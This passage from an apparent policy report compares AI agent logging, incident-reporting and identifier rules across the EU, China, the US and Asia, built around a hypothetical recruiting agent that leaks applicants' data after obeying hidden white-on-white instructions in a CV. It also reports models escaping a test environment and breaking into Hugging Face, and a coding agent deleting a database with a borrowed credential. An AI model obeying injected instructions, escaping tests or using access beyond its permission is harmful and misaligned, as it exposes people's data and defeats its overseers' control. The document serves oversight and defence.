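Two sets of Chinese rules on online services also require providers to keep logs but do not themselves set a retention period. Article 28 of the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms requires providers to keep network logs "in accordance with law" and to cooperate with official inspections. Article 16 of the deep-synthesis provisions, which have applied since January 2023 to services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, requires providers to keep logs as other laws and state rules prescribe. A company that uses an agent only internally may fall outside most of China's rules on AI services, but the law firm Reed Smith warns that regulators are likely to treat an agent as a public service once a company packages it as a product for customers or suppliers.

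The 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content set a retention period only for content supplied without a visible label. Providers normally have to add this label, but under Article 9 a user may ask for a version without one, and the provider may supply it if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep information about who received the content, with related logs, for at least six months. This helps to trace an unlabelled image or text to the person who asked for it, but the rule does not require a log of everything an agent does.

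The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to assess the impact in advance when they use personal data for automated decisions, handle sensitive data or pass data to others. Under Article 56, they must keep the assessment report and a record of the processing for at least three years. Since 2025, regulations on network data security have set the same minimum for records of handing personal data to another company, including a contractor. These records describe processing that the company planned, so they would not normally include an email that an agent sends on an attacker's instructions.

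Chinese law also limits what companies may keep. The Personal Information Protection Law restricts storage of personal information to the shortest time necessary for the purpose, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. The 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit providers from unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that can identify a user.

### The July 2026 guidelines for agents

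China's closest equivalent to a logging rule for agents is guidance. On 1 July 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued its security guidelines for deploying and using agents, after a consultation from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

The March draft responded mainly to the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people in China had installed on their own machines. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026) reports that the draft called on companies to log and review all agent activity and to keep a central register of approved agents. According to Reed Smith, the purpose was auditability and traceability within the company's own IT environment. The draft focused particularly on "shadow agents", which employees run without permission, and recommended scanning networks to find them. The activity logs would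 help an employer discover that an agent existed, whereas a provider's log under the EU Act covers an agent already known to exist.

MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) lists the measures that the final guidelines set out for an agent's whole life: a security assessment before use, hardening before deployment, strict control of permissions throughout, and secure erasure of all data when a company retires the agent. Neither MLex nor the two law firms report a retention period for logs.

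Erasing an agent's data when it is retired could destroy evidence. Suppose a company retires an agent four months after an unnoticed leak. If "all data" includes the logs, following the advice literally would mean deleting the records of the leak two months before the Cybersecurity Law's minimum retention period ends. The law takes precedence over the guidance, and USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guidelines as support for secure use in line with that law. The sensible course is to move the logs to separate storage before wiping the agent.

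The guidelines are not binding, although MLex writes that they "require" these steps. *网络安全标准实践指南* ("Cybersecurity Standards Practice Guide") (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the same series, describes the series as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. An authority applying the Cybersecurity Law could still treat the agent guidelines as evidence of what reasonable security is. An April 2026 guide from AIIA, a Chinese industry alliance, has a similar status. Traceable risk is one of the guide's three principles for agents like OpenClaw.

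In July the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) presents it as the first of its kind in the world. The drafters, led by China Mobile and two state bodies, are to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. The standard will cover agents offered to the public, so an agent that a company builds only for its own staff would probably not be covered. TC260 and other standard setters continue to publish guidance, including draft requirements on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools (MLex, *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*, 2026).

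### Network events and system behaviour

The two six-month rules cover different records. The Cybersecurity Law covers records of network logins, connections, faults and attacks. A network log might show that a server connected to an outside mail service at 10:42 and transferred a file. The AI Act covers records of how the system functions, so its log should come closer to showing which summary the agent was working from when it requested the email. A company with only the network log would know when the data left but would struggle to explain why.

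The Chinese rule is broader in one respect, because it applies to anyone who runs a network, whatever the agent on it does. The coding agent that deleted a company's database falls outside Article 12 of the AI Act, but in China the same company would have to keep six months of network logs. Those logs might well show the login with the borrowed credential, but not the error that led the agent to look for one.

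The rules also differ in who is meant to read the logs. The Chinese provisions on algorithms put the duty to keep logs in the same paragraph as the duty to support inspections by the internet regulator, the police and other authorities. *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) that draws on the government's May 2026 policy on agents, gives a reason for official involvement. It argues that the network security of agents is not a private matter for companies and users, because harm can spread through the whole industry and reach huge numbers of people. Under the AI Act, which resembles product safety law, the provider reads the log to find faults in its product, and the deployer reads it to supervise the product in use.

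The EU and Chinese rules differ in emphasis. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority can demand access to logs under a provider's control if it gives reasons. Chinese companies have strong reasons to read their own logs. Neither set of rules gives an applicant whose data leaked a direct right to the complete trace.

In China, missing logs might come to official attention after a data security incident. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) lists such incidents among regulators' three priorities this year, alongside transfers abroad and data collection by apps. Regulators do penalise poor record-keeping, at least in finance. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reports that the central bank penalised a bank and the responsible staff for violations that included breaches of the bank's duties to retain information.

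The table lists the main retention periods. From 2 December 2027, all the AI Act duties in it apply to systems with a listed high-risk use.

| Instrument | Who keeps the record | What | How long | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Suited to the purpose; at least 6 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Suited to the purpose; at least 6 months | Yes |
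| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical and quality documentation, declaration of conformity | 10 years from market entry or first use | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19(2) and 26(6) | Financial institutions | Automatic logs, as part of their financial documentation | As financial law requires | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | Controller | Personal data, including data in logs | No longer than necessary | Yes |
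| China, Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Network operators | Logs of network operation and security events | At least 6 months | Yes |
| China, labelling measures, Article 9 | Providers of AI-generated content | Recipients of content without a visible label, and related logs | At least 6 months | Yes |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 56 | Companies handling personal data | Impact assessments and processing records | At least 3 years | Yes |
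| China, algorithm provisions, Article 28 | Providers of recommendation algorithms | Network logs | As other laws require | Yes |
| China, deep-synthesis provisions, Article 16 | Providers of deep-synthesis services | Log information | As other laws require | Yes |
| China, TC260 agent guidelines | Organisations using agents | All agent activity (March draft) | No period reported | No |

### The leak after nine months

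The agent sent the applicants' details to the attacker on 3 March 2028. If the provider treats six months as sufficient, it can delete the five log entries on or after 3 September, so they may be gone by the time the applicant complains in early December.

The staffing firm might still find the sent message in its own mail account, with the time, the recipient and the attachment. The message would prove the leak and identify the account the agent used, but the firm could not trace the leak to CV 187 from it. A recruiter who sent the file by mistake could have left the same message. The technical documentation, available until the late 2030s, would help the firm argue that the agent was capable of such an error, but would not show that it made one.

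The outcome in China would be similar. The six months of network logs would also have expired. The impact assessment and processing records, kept for three years, would show that the firm had used an agent on applicants' data and had passed the data to its provider, but they would contain nothing about the attacker.

In the EU, this result would change if "appropriate to the intended purpose" were read to require a longer retention period. If the period were one year, the log would still exist in December and the investigator could trace the email back to the CV in an afternoon. But by the time an authority considered whether the provider had to keep the log that long, the entries would already be gone.

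### What storage would cost

Providers might object that long retention is too expensive. An invented but fairly heavy load gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose a provider's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day for all its customers, each task produces 200 events, and each event takes up 2 kB:

10,000 × 200 × 2 kB = 4,000,000 kB, or 4 GB a day.

At 4 GB a day, six months of logs (182.5 days) take up 730 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. The total then stays level, because the provider deletes the oldest day's logs as it adds each new day's. Keeping logs for nine months would take about 1.1 TB, three years about 4.4 TB and ten years 14.6 TB. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte a month, storage costs about $15 a month for six months of logs and about $290 a month for ten years of logs, excluding backups and the work of searching the logs.

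A two-kilobyte event has room for a time, some version numbers and a pointer, but not for the model's input text. Suppose 50 of the 200 events are calls to the model and the provider stores 100 kB of text with each. That adds 50 GB a day, or about 9.1 TB over six months, which is more than twelve times the size of the events. Much of this text repeats from one call to the next, so the provider could save space by storing only what is new. Even without that saving, the bill would be less than $200 a month at the same price, so cost is a weak argument for deleting logs after six months, at least for a business of this size.

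### The case for deleting logs

Data protection law provides a stronger objection to keeping logs for years. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a company may keep data that identify people only for as long as the purpose of processing them requires. The agent's log contains hundreds of CVs from people the firm did not hire. It also records the time of each recruiter's instructions to the second, which an employer could later use to measure how fast staff work. Almost all of the 10,000 tasks each day harm nobody, so a provider that keeps everything for years stores a great deal of personal data for a few investigations.

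The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, concludes that when another legal requirement applies, companies must keep the logs for whichever period is longer. That works when the other law sets a minimum, as financial rules do, but not for storage limitation, which sets a maximum that varies with the purpose. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for a company's retention schedule, which seems the safer reading. A company can rely on its legal obligation to justify keeping logs for those six months. To keep them longer, it has to explain why the system's purpose requires it, and a general wish to have evidence in case something goes wrong is a poor explanation.

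One option is to remove personal details and keep the rest. Flux Point Studios recommends logging only what the three aims of Article 12 require and replacing names with codes where possible. *Day 29｜SIEM-ready 稽核日誌與 air-gap 離線更新包* (Fngi, 2026), a developer's post on audit logs for AI safety filters, describes a design that stores a fingerprint of each text in the main log and the text itself in a separate, restricted store. Staff can retrieve the text only for an authorised investigation. Fewer people can then read a CV, but the data remain personal as long as someone can link the code to the applicant.

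Redaction can also destroy the evidence. A program that strips email addresses from the log to protect applicants would also strip the attacker's, and one that shortens long documents might cut the white-on-white text. The provider would do better to redact by role, masking the applicants' contact details but keeping the recipient of every outgoing message.

Companies can also keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. The recruiting agent's provider could keep everything for six months, then delete the full texts and most of the events. It would keep only the linked entries behind each action that reached the outside world, for two years. With one such action per task and five entries of 2 kB for each, these entries would take up 100 MB a day, or 73 GB over two years. The provider has to keep everything for the first six months because the stored texts may count as part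 of the log that Article 19 covers.

Under this schedule, the investigator in December 2028 would still have the five entries for the leaked email but not the texts they point to. The source entry would still name CV 187 and give its fingerprint. If the staffing firm's applicant database still held that CV, the investigator could confirm that it was the same file and find the hidden instructions in it. But storage limitation applies to the database too. If the firm had deleted rejected applicants' CVs after six months, the last copy would be gone, and the investigator could identify the file by its number but not read it.

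A company can also use a legal hold, which suspends deletion of records that may matter to a dispute or an investigation. This lets it keep logs of ordinary tasks for a short period and logs of suspicious tasks for longer. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data for legal claims, and people can ask a company to preserve their data for claims of their own. Courts may separately order a company to disclose evidence, but the company cannot disclose a log that no longer exists.

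A hold works only if somebody places it before the deletion date, and in the staffing firm's case nobody knew there was anything to hold. The provider could have automated the hold with a rule that preserved the full trace whenever the agent sent a file to an address the firm had never used before. That rule would have saved the entries, the summary and the text of CV 187. It would also have preserved many harmless traces, so the provider would have needed someone to review the held traces and release the harmless ones.

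## Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents

A rule that saves suspicious traces helps only if somebody reads them. Monitoring means reading the logs, together with complaints and test results, to check whether the system still works as it should. Incident reporting means telling an authority that the system has caused serious harm. A company can log without doing either. The staffing firm's provider logged the email of 3 March 2028, but nobody read the entries, so nobody had anything to report until an applicant complained nine months later.

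### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider must use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The recruiting agent's provider would have to do this if the agent began exchanging messages with agents that applicants use to look for jobs.

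The provider must describe its monitoring in a written plan. The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan, with a list of the elements the plan must contain, by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced the binding template with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed high-risk uses begin to apply.

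The change gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to their product, but it leaves authorities without a compulsory list to enforce. If the recruiting agent's provider planned to track only the accuracy and fairness of its rankings, an authority would have to argue that the plan was not proportionate to the risks of an agent that can send email. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for ten years, so an investigator in December 2028 could still check whether it covered outgoing messages.

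### The deployer's duty to watch, warn and suspend

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system's operation according to its instructions for use, and to pass relevant information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred. If a recruiter had noticed in March that the agent had emailed a stranger, the firm would have had grounds to suspend it that day.

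A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the draft treats the provider as unreachable, and the deployer takes over its reporting duties.

Article 26(5) ties the firm's monitoring duty to the instructions for use, which limits what the firm must watch. If the instructions tell recruiters to check shortlists for bias but do not mention email, the firm could reasonably argue that it met this duty without monitoring the agent's email. Suspending an agent is more complicated than closing a program. The firm would need to revoke the agent's credentials and stop any sub-agents and scheduled tasks, while keeping the logs and the agent's memory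 for the investigation.

### When an update becomes a substantial modification

Agents change often after release. An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider does this assessment itself, so the provider is also the first to judge whether a new one is needed.

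A new model can affect compliance even when the product looks the same. Suppose the provider replaces the recruiting agent's model with one that ranks candidates better but follows hidden instructions more often. The agent is now less resistant to attack, which bears on the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. If the provider had planned for model replacements and documented the tests that each new model must pass, the swap would probably not be a substantial modification. A line in the documentation reserving the right to change models should not be enough, because the Act calls for the provider to determine such changes in advance. A model developer may also update a hosted model without any action by the provider, which would notice only if it recorded model versions or repeated its tests.

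New tools are easier to judge. An agent that only reads CVs can produce a bad shortlist, but if it can also send email, it can leak the whole applicant file. Adding the email tool after an assessment that did not consider it may therefore well be a substantial modification. If the staffing firm connected the tool itself, Article 25 could make the firm the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties.

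Memory is the hardest case. The Act allows for systems that continue to learn after release, and does not treat changes that the provider determined in advance as substantial modifications. Writing notes to a file does not change an agent's model, but the notes can change its behaviour as much as retraining would. On the more sensible reading, switching on a memory feature may be a substantial modification, while each new note is ordinary operation that the provider should monitor. The Commission is preparing guidelines on the subject.

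### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

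The Commission published draft guidance on this definition in September 2025. The final version was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission had still not published it in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The draft gives "indirectly" a broad meaning. If a recruitment tool discards qualified candidates because of their ethnicity and the employer considers only those who pass, the tool has indirectly caused the harm even though a person made the final choice. Harm counts if it would probably not have happened without the malfunction. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by the system's users.

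The draft is much narrower than the Act's wording on fundamental rights. The Act does not require an infringement to be serious, but the Commission would make it reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is a fair concern, but the limit could also hide a pattern. If twenty employers each had a small leak through the same flaw and none reported it, an authority could not connect the leaks.

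The draft's test for property damage is whether it prevents the property's intended use, with a minimum of 5% of the purchase price. This test suits a machine better than a database, which may have no purchase price and may be fully restorable from a backup. For critical infrastructure, the draft does cover data, and treats the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. The database that the coding agent deleted would fall outside Article 73 anyway, because a general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system.

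### Deadlines and the evidence

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that lacks information can file an incomplete report and complete it later.

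Under the 2026 amendment, reports generally go to the European Commission's AI Office if the same company or group develops both the model and the system built on it. The recruiting agent's provider uses another company's model, so it would report to a national authority. The AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to retain all the data it needs to assess compliance, which would override their ordinary deletion schedules.

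After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system while investigating in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Examples in the draft guidance include updating the software of the components involved, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

This rule can conflict with the need to stop the harm. The recruiting agent's provider would want to block hidden instructions at once, but changing the system prompt could make it impossible to test why the agent obeyed them. Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before making the change, but not to wait for their permission. A careful provider would save a copy of the prompt, settings, memory and logs, notify the authority, and then install the fix. It should also suspend scheduled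 log deletion and ask the model's developer not to retire the version that was running at the time.

### Whether the duties already apply

The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules, the logging requirement and the deployer's duties. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change their start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* therefore treats both articles as in force since that date for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

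This reading is doubtful because both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. More likely, providers of recruitment agents have no duty to monitor or report under these articles before 2 December 2027. The exemption for designs already on the market by then covers monitoring and reporting as well as logging.

Providers may also have trouble finding the right authority. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its overview, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their national contact points, and three more countries were awaiting final decisions.

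### Developers of the most capable models

A separate duty already applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these developers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

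The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so a voluntary code of practice provides the details for models. It gives developers who sign it two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

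The reporting duty had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research and testing before release. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

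Article 55 would probably not reveal the staffing firm's leak. The developer of the underlying model would have seen one request to use an email tool among millions, without knowing whether the recipient was legitimate.

### Short deadlines in China and high thresholds in the United States

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's shortest reporting deadlines come from general cybersecurity law. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report to the provincial internet regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report to the police and the agency responsible for their sector, and central government bodies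 have two hours to report internally. Operators must also submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

These deadlines apply only to incidents graded "relatively major" or worse. An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than one million people or causes direct losses of more than five million yuan (about $700,000). A leak of several hundred CVs would fall far below the first threshold. The staffing firm would instead have to follow the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to notify the authorities immediately of a leak of any size, and normally to tell the people affected.

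The Chinese measures cover harm from software defects and human error as well as attacks, and they apply whatever the system's purpose. A coding agent that deleted a database and caused losses of six million yuan would therefore trigger the four-hour deadline. The EU's AI Act would normally not require the same deletion to be reported. However, four hours is seldom enough time to establish why an agent deleted a database, although it is enough to report the loss.

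The American state laws apply only to companies that develop the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred.

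Both states define an incident the same way, as does Illinois's SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

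Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets all of these conditions. The models bypassed restrictions, but public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it, and the limited damage made it hard to prove a greater risk of catastrophe. In effect, the law requires a developer to answer these questions before it reports, although the report should help to answer them. Even a mandatory report needs to include little more than the date and a short summary, which would not be enough to reconstruct what an agent did.

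Neither the recruiting agent's leak nor the deleted database would come close to meeting the American definition. Ordinary data-breach laws might require the staffing firm to notify people, but the notice would not have to explain the agent's part in the leak.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No practical effect on listed uses before 2 December 2027 |
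| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | In force |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | In force |
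| China, incident reporting measures | Network operator | "Relatively major" incident or worse | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

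### Advice in Singapore and Hong Kong, and the gap in the UK

Singapore has no comparable reporting duty for agents, but its advice on monitoring them is more specific than anything in the AI Act. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends releasing agents gradually, continuing to test them after release, and prioritising the monitoring of high-impact actions such as payments and database changes. Alerts can come from fixed thresholds, from software that looks for unusual behaviour, or from other agents that act as monitors. The company should decide in advance which alerts a person can review later and which must stop the agent at once.

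The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore considers the same problem from an attacker's point of view in its addendum on securing agentic AI, released for consultation in October 2025. It advises companies to map an agent's workflow and look for risks at each step. For the recruiting agent, the map would show that text from strangers enters through the CVs and can reach a tool that sends data out of the company.

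Hong Kong's guidance on agents, published in August 2026, is also voluntary. It is part of privacy regulation and focuses mainly on the personal data an agent handles. It builds on the Privacy Commissioner's 2024 model framework for AI, which recommends an incident response plan in which a company defines what counts as an incident, monitors for it, reports it, contains it, investigates it and recovers. Singapore's focus on actions would suit the coding agent better, because a deleted database may not contain any personal data. For the leak, both approaches would focus on the email with the applicants' details attached.

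The UK has no general AI law, and no duty to report an incident just because it involves AI. Its AI Security Institute tests and researches advanced models, but has no statutory power to demand a company's logs. A UK staffing firm would have to report the leak to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours under the UK GDPR, unless the leak was unlikely to put people at risk. Separate rules cover fields such as medical devices and essential services. If a coding agent deleted an ordinary company's commercial records, the company would usually not have to report it under any of these rules.

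### What monitoring would have caught

The staffing firm's leak left a clear sign, because screening applicants does not normally involve emailing strangers. The provider's monitoring plan would have to cover the agent's outgoing actions as well as the quality of its shortlists to catch it. A simple rule could flag every task in which the agent writes to an address the customer has never used.

If one in 200 of the provider's 10,000 daily tasks involves a new address, the rule produces 50 alerts a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. Checking them at five minutes each takes 125 hours and might uncover only one attack. If the rule also requires the attachment to contain more than one applicant's details, alerts might drop to two a day, which a reviewer could check in five hours a month. But an attacker who knew about the second condition could avoid alerts by having the agent send one applicant's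 details at a time.

The provider could also look for the attack before it succeeds. A program can compare the text extracted from a CV with the text visible on the page, which would reveal white-on-white instructions. Because this check would miss instructions written in ordinary visible text, the provider could also submit test CVs with harmless hidden instructions every month, and after each model update, to measure how often the agent obeys them. A rise after an update would be a reason to withdraw the update, even if no customer had complained.

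### The leak and the reporting clock

The reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the nine months without a report do not alone breach Article 73. Suppose the applicant complains on 4 December 2028, and on 6 December the firm finds the sent email with the applicants' details attached. Under the draft guidance, if the firm considers this a serious incident, it has until 7 December to tell the provider. If the provider learns of it that day, it must report by 22 December at the latest.

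Article 73 counts the 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that the deployer's knowledge starts the 15 days for both companies, which would bring the deadline forward to 21 December. The Commission's draft counts from the provider's awareness, which is more workable because a provider cannot report an incident it does not know about. The draft's reading favors a deployer that is slow to inform the provider, though that deployer would breach its own duty to do so.

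It is uncertain whether the leak is a serious incident. Nobody was injured and no infrastructure failed, so it would have to count as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, and the agent clearly malfunctioned. But a successful attack does not prove that anyone broke the law. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that unauthorised access to data does not by itself show that security measures were inadequate. An authority would have to show that the firm or the provider had neglected a known risk. The provider's failure to monitor outgoing email might help to show this.

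The draft's requirement of a large scale is another obstacle. The draft's main examples involve discrimination against whole groups, and a few hundred applicants at one firm may be too few. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the same hidden text had worked on dozens of the provider's customers. The provider could find that out only by searching its other customers' traces, and the traces from March may already be gone.

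The first report would probably be the one required by the GDPR. The staffing firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, so by 9 December, and must also tell the applicants if they face a high risk. A fraudulent message built from leaked details is good evidence of high risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the GDPR and AI incident reports can run in parallel, and that the Commission's draft form for AI incidents has a field for other reports on the same event. But if nobody files the AI incident report, the authority that supervises the agent may never learn of the flaw.

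### Data the provider cannot see

Providers object that Article 72 requires them to monitor systems whose data they do not hold. This objection is weak for the recruiting agent, because the provider hosts it and stores the traces, but much stronger when a deployer runs an agent on its own servers. The Act lets deployers supply data for monitoring and requires them to pass on relevant information, but it gives providers no general right to deployers' logs. Deployers have reasons to withhold these logs, which contain personal data and business secrets and may expose deployers' mistakes.

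A contract can narrow the gap without giving the provider everything. The deployer could run the provider's detection software on its own servers and send back only totals, such as the number of blocked emails for each model version. When an alert proves genuine, the deployer could also send the relevant tool calls with the applicants' details masked. The provider would then be able to see from the totals that an update had made things worse across many customers, which no single deployer could see. It could not learn the cause from totals, so the deployer would still have to preserve the full trace for investigators.

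China's incident reporting measures offer a model for such contracts. Under the measures, network operators must require the companies that maintain or secure their systems to report incidents to them promptly and help deal with those incidents. A similar clause could apply in the opposite direction, requiring the staffing firm to warn its provider about suspicious tool calls before the firm knows whether they amount to a serious incident.

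Other proposals would give governments a larger role. In a 2024 paper on monitoring AI after deployment, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose that governments combine information on how companies integrate models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents follow. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, would protect confidential information, and would give authorities the power to demand details after a serious event. Combined reports would help an authority notice that several recruiting agents had begun to email strangers, but it could find the CV responsible only if it knew which company to ask and that company had kept the trace.

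## Agent identifiers and registration

An agent identifier shows which agent, or which running copy of it, is acting, and may link the agent to a responsible party. The identifier is sent with the agent's requests, so the mail services, websites and banks that receive them can keep it in their own records. If an authority later investigates a leak, the identifier can help it find out which company to ask, and help that company find the right trace among thousands.

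Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, according to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and the rest let them use a human employee's credentials. If the staffing firm's agent logs in to the mail service as a recruiter, the service's records will show that the recruiter sent the applicants' details.

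### Product, running copy and owner

An identifier can refer to an AI agent product, to one running copy of it (an instance), or to the person or firm behind it. After the staffing firm's leak, the first would show which product was involved, the second which copy, and the third who was behind it.

| Level | In the recruiting example | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
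| Product | The recruiting agent, its version and its underlying model | Which other customers use the version that obeyed the hidden text? | Which customer's copy leaked the data |
| Running copy | The copy that handled task 4471, and the sub-agent it started | Which trace should the investigator open? | Who was using that copy |
| Person or firm | Recruiter account 31, the staffing firm and the provider | Whom should the mail company or an authority contact? | What the agent did and why |

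The AI Act identifies agents mainly at the product level. Providers of most systems with a listed high-risk use must register them in an EU database. A private staffing firm that uses such an agent does not have to register its use, and the Act does not require the agent to show its registration to the services it contacts.

One running copy is harder to define. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define an instance by its user and its context, which makes it roughly one chat session. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from there, the new branch is a new instance. A saved session that the user reopens should keep its old identifier. This working definition leaves out memory, which is a problem for agents that read notes from earlier tasks. If a note from February caused an action in March, the March identifier would lead to the wrong session unless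 it also linked to the February one.

In December 2028, after the provider has deleted its log, the staffing firm finds the sent email but cannot tell whether the agent or a recruiter sent it. The firm would know if the agent had written its instance identifier into the email's header, the technical information that accompanies a message. It would still not learn about CV 187, because the identifier would lead to a trace that no longer exists.

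### What the identifier carries and who sees it

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, developed the idea of agent identifiers with different co-authors in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. A designer has to choose which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. A purchase may need an identifier even if a routine web search does not. For a payment, the identifier might be visible to the bank but not to the recipient.

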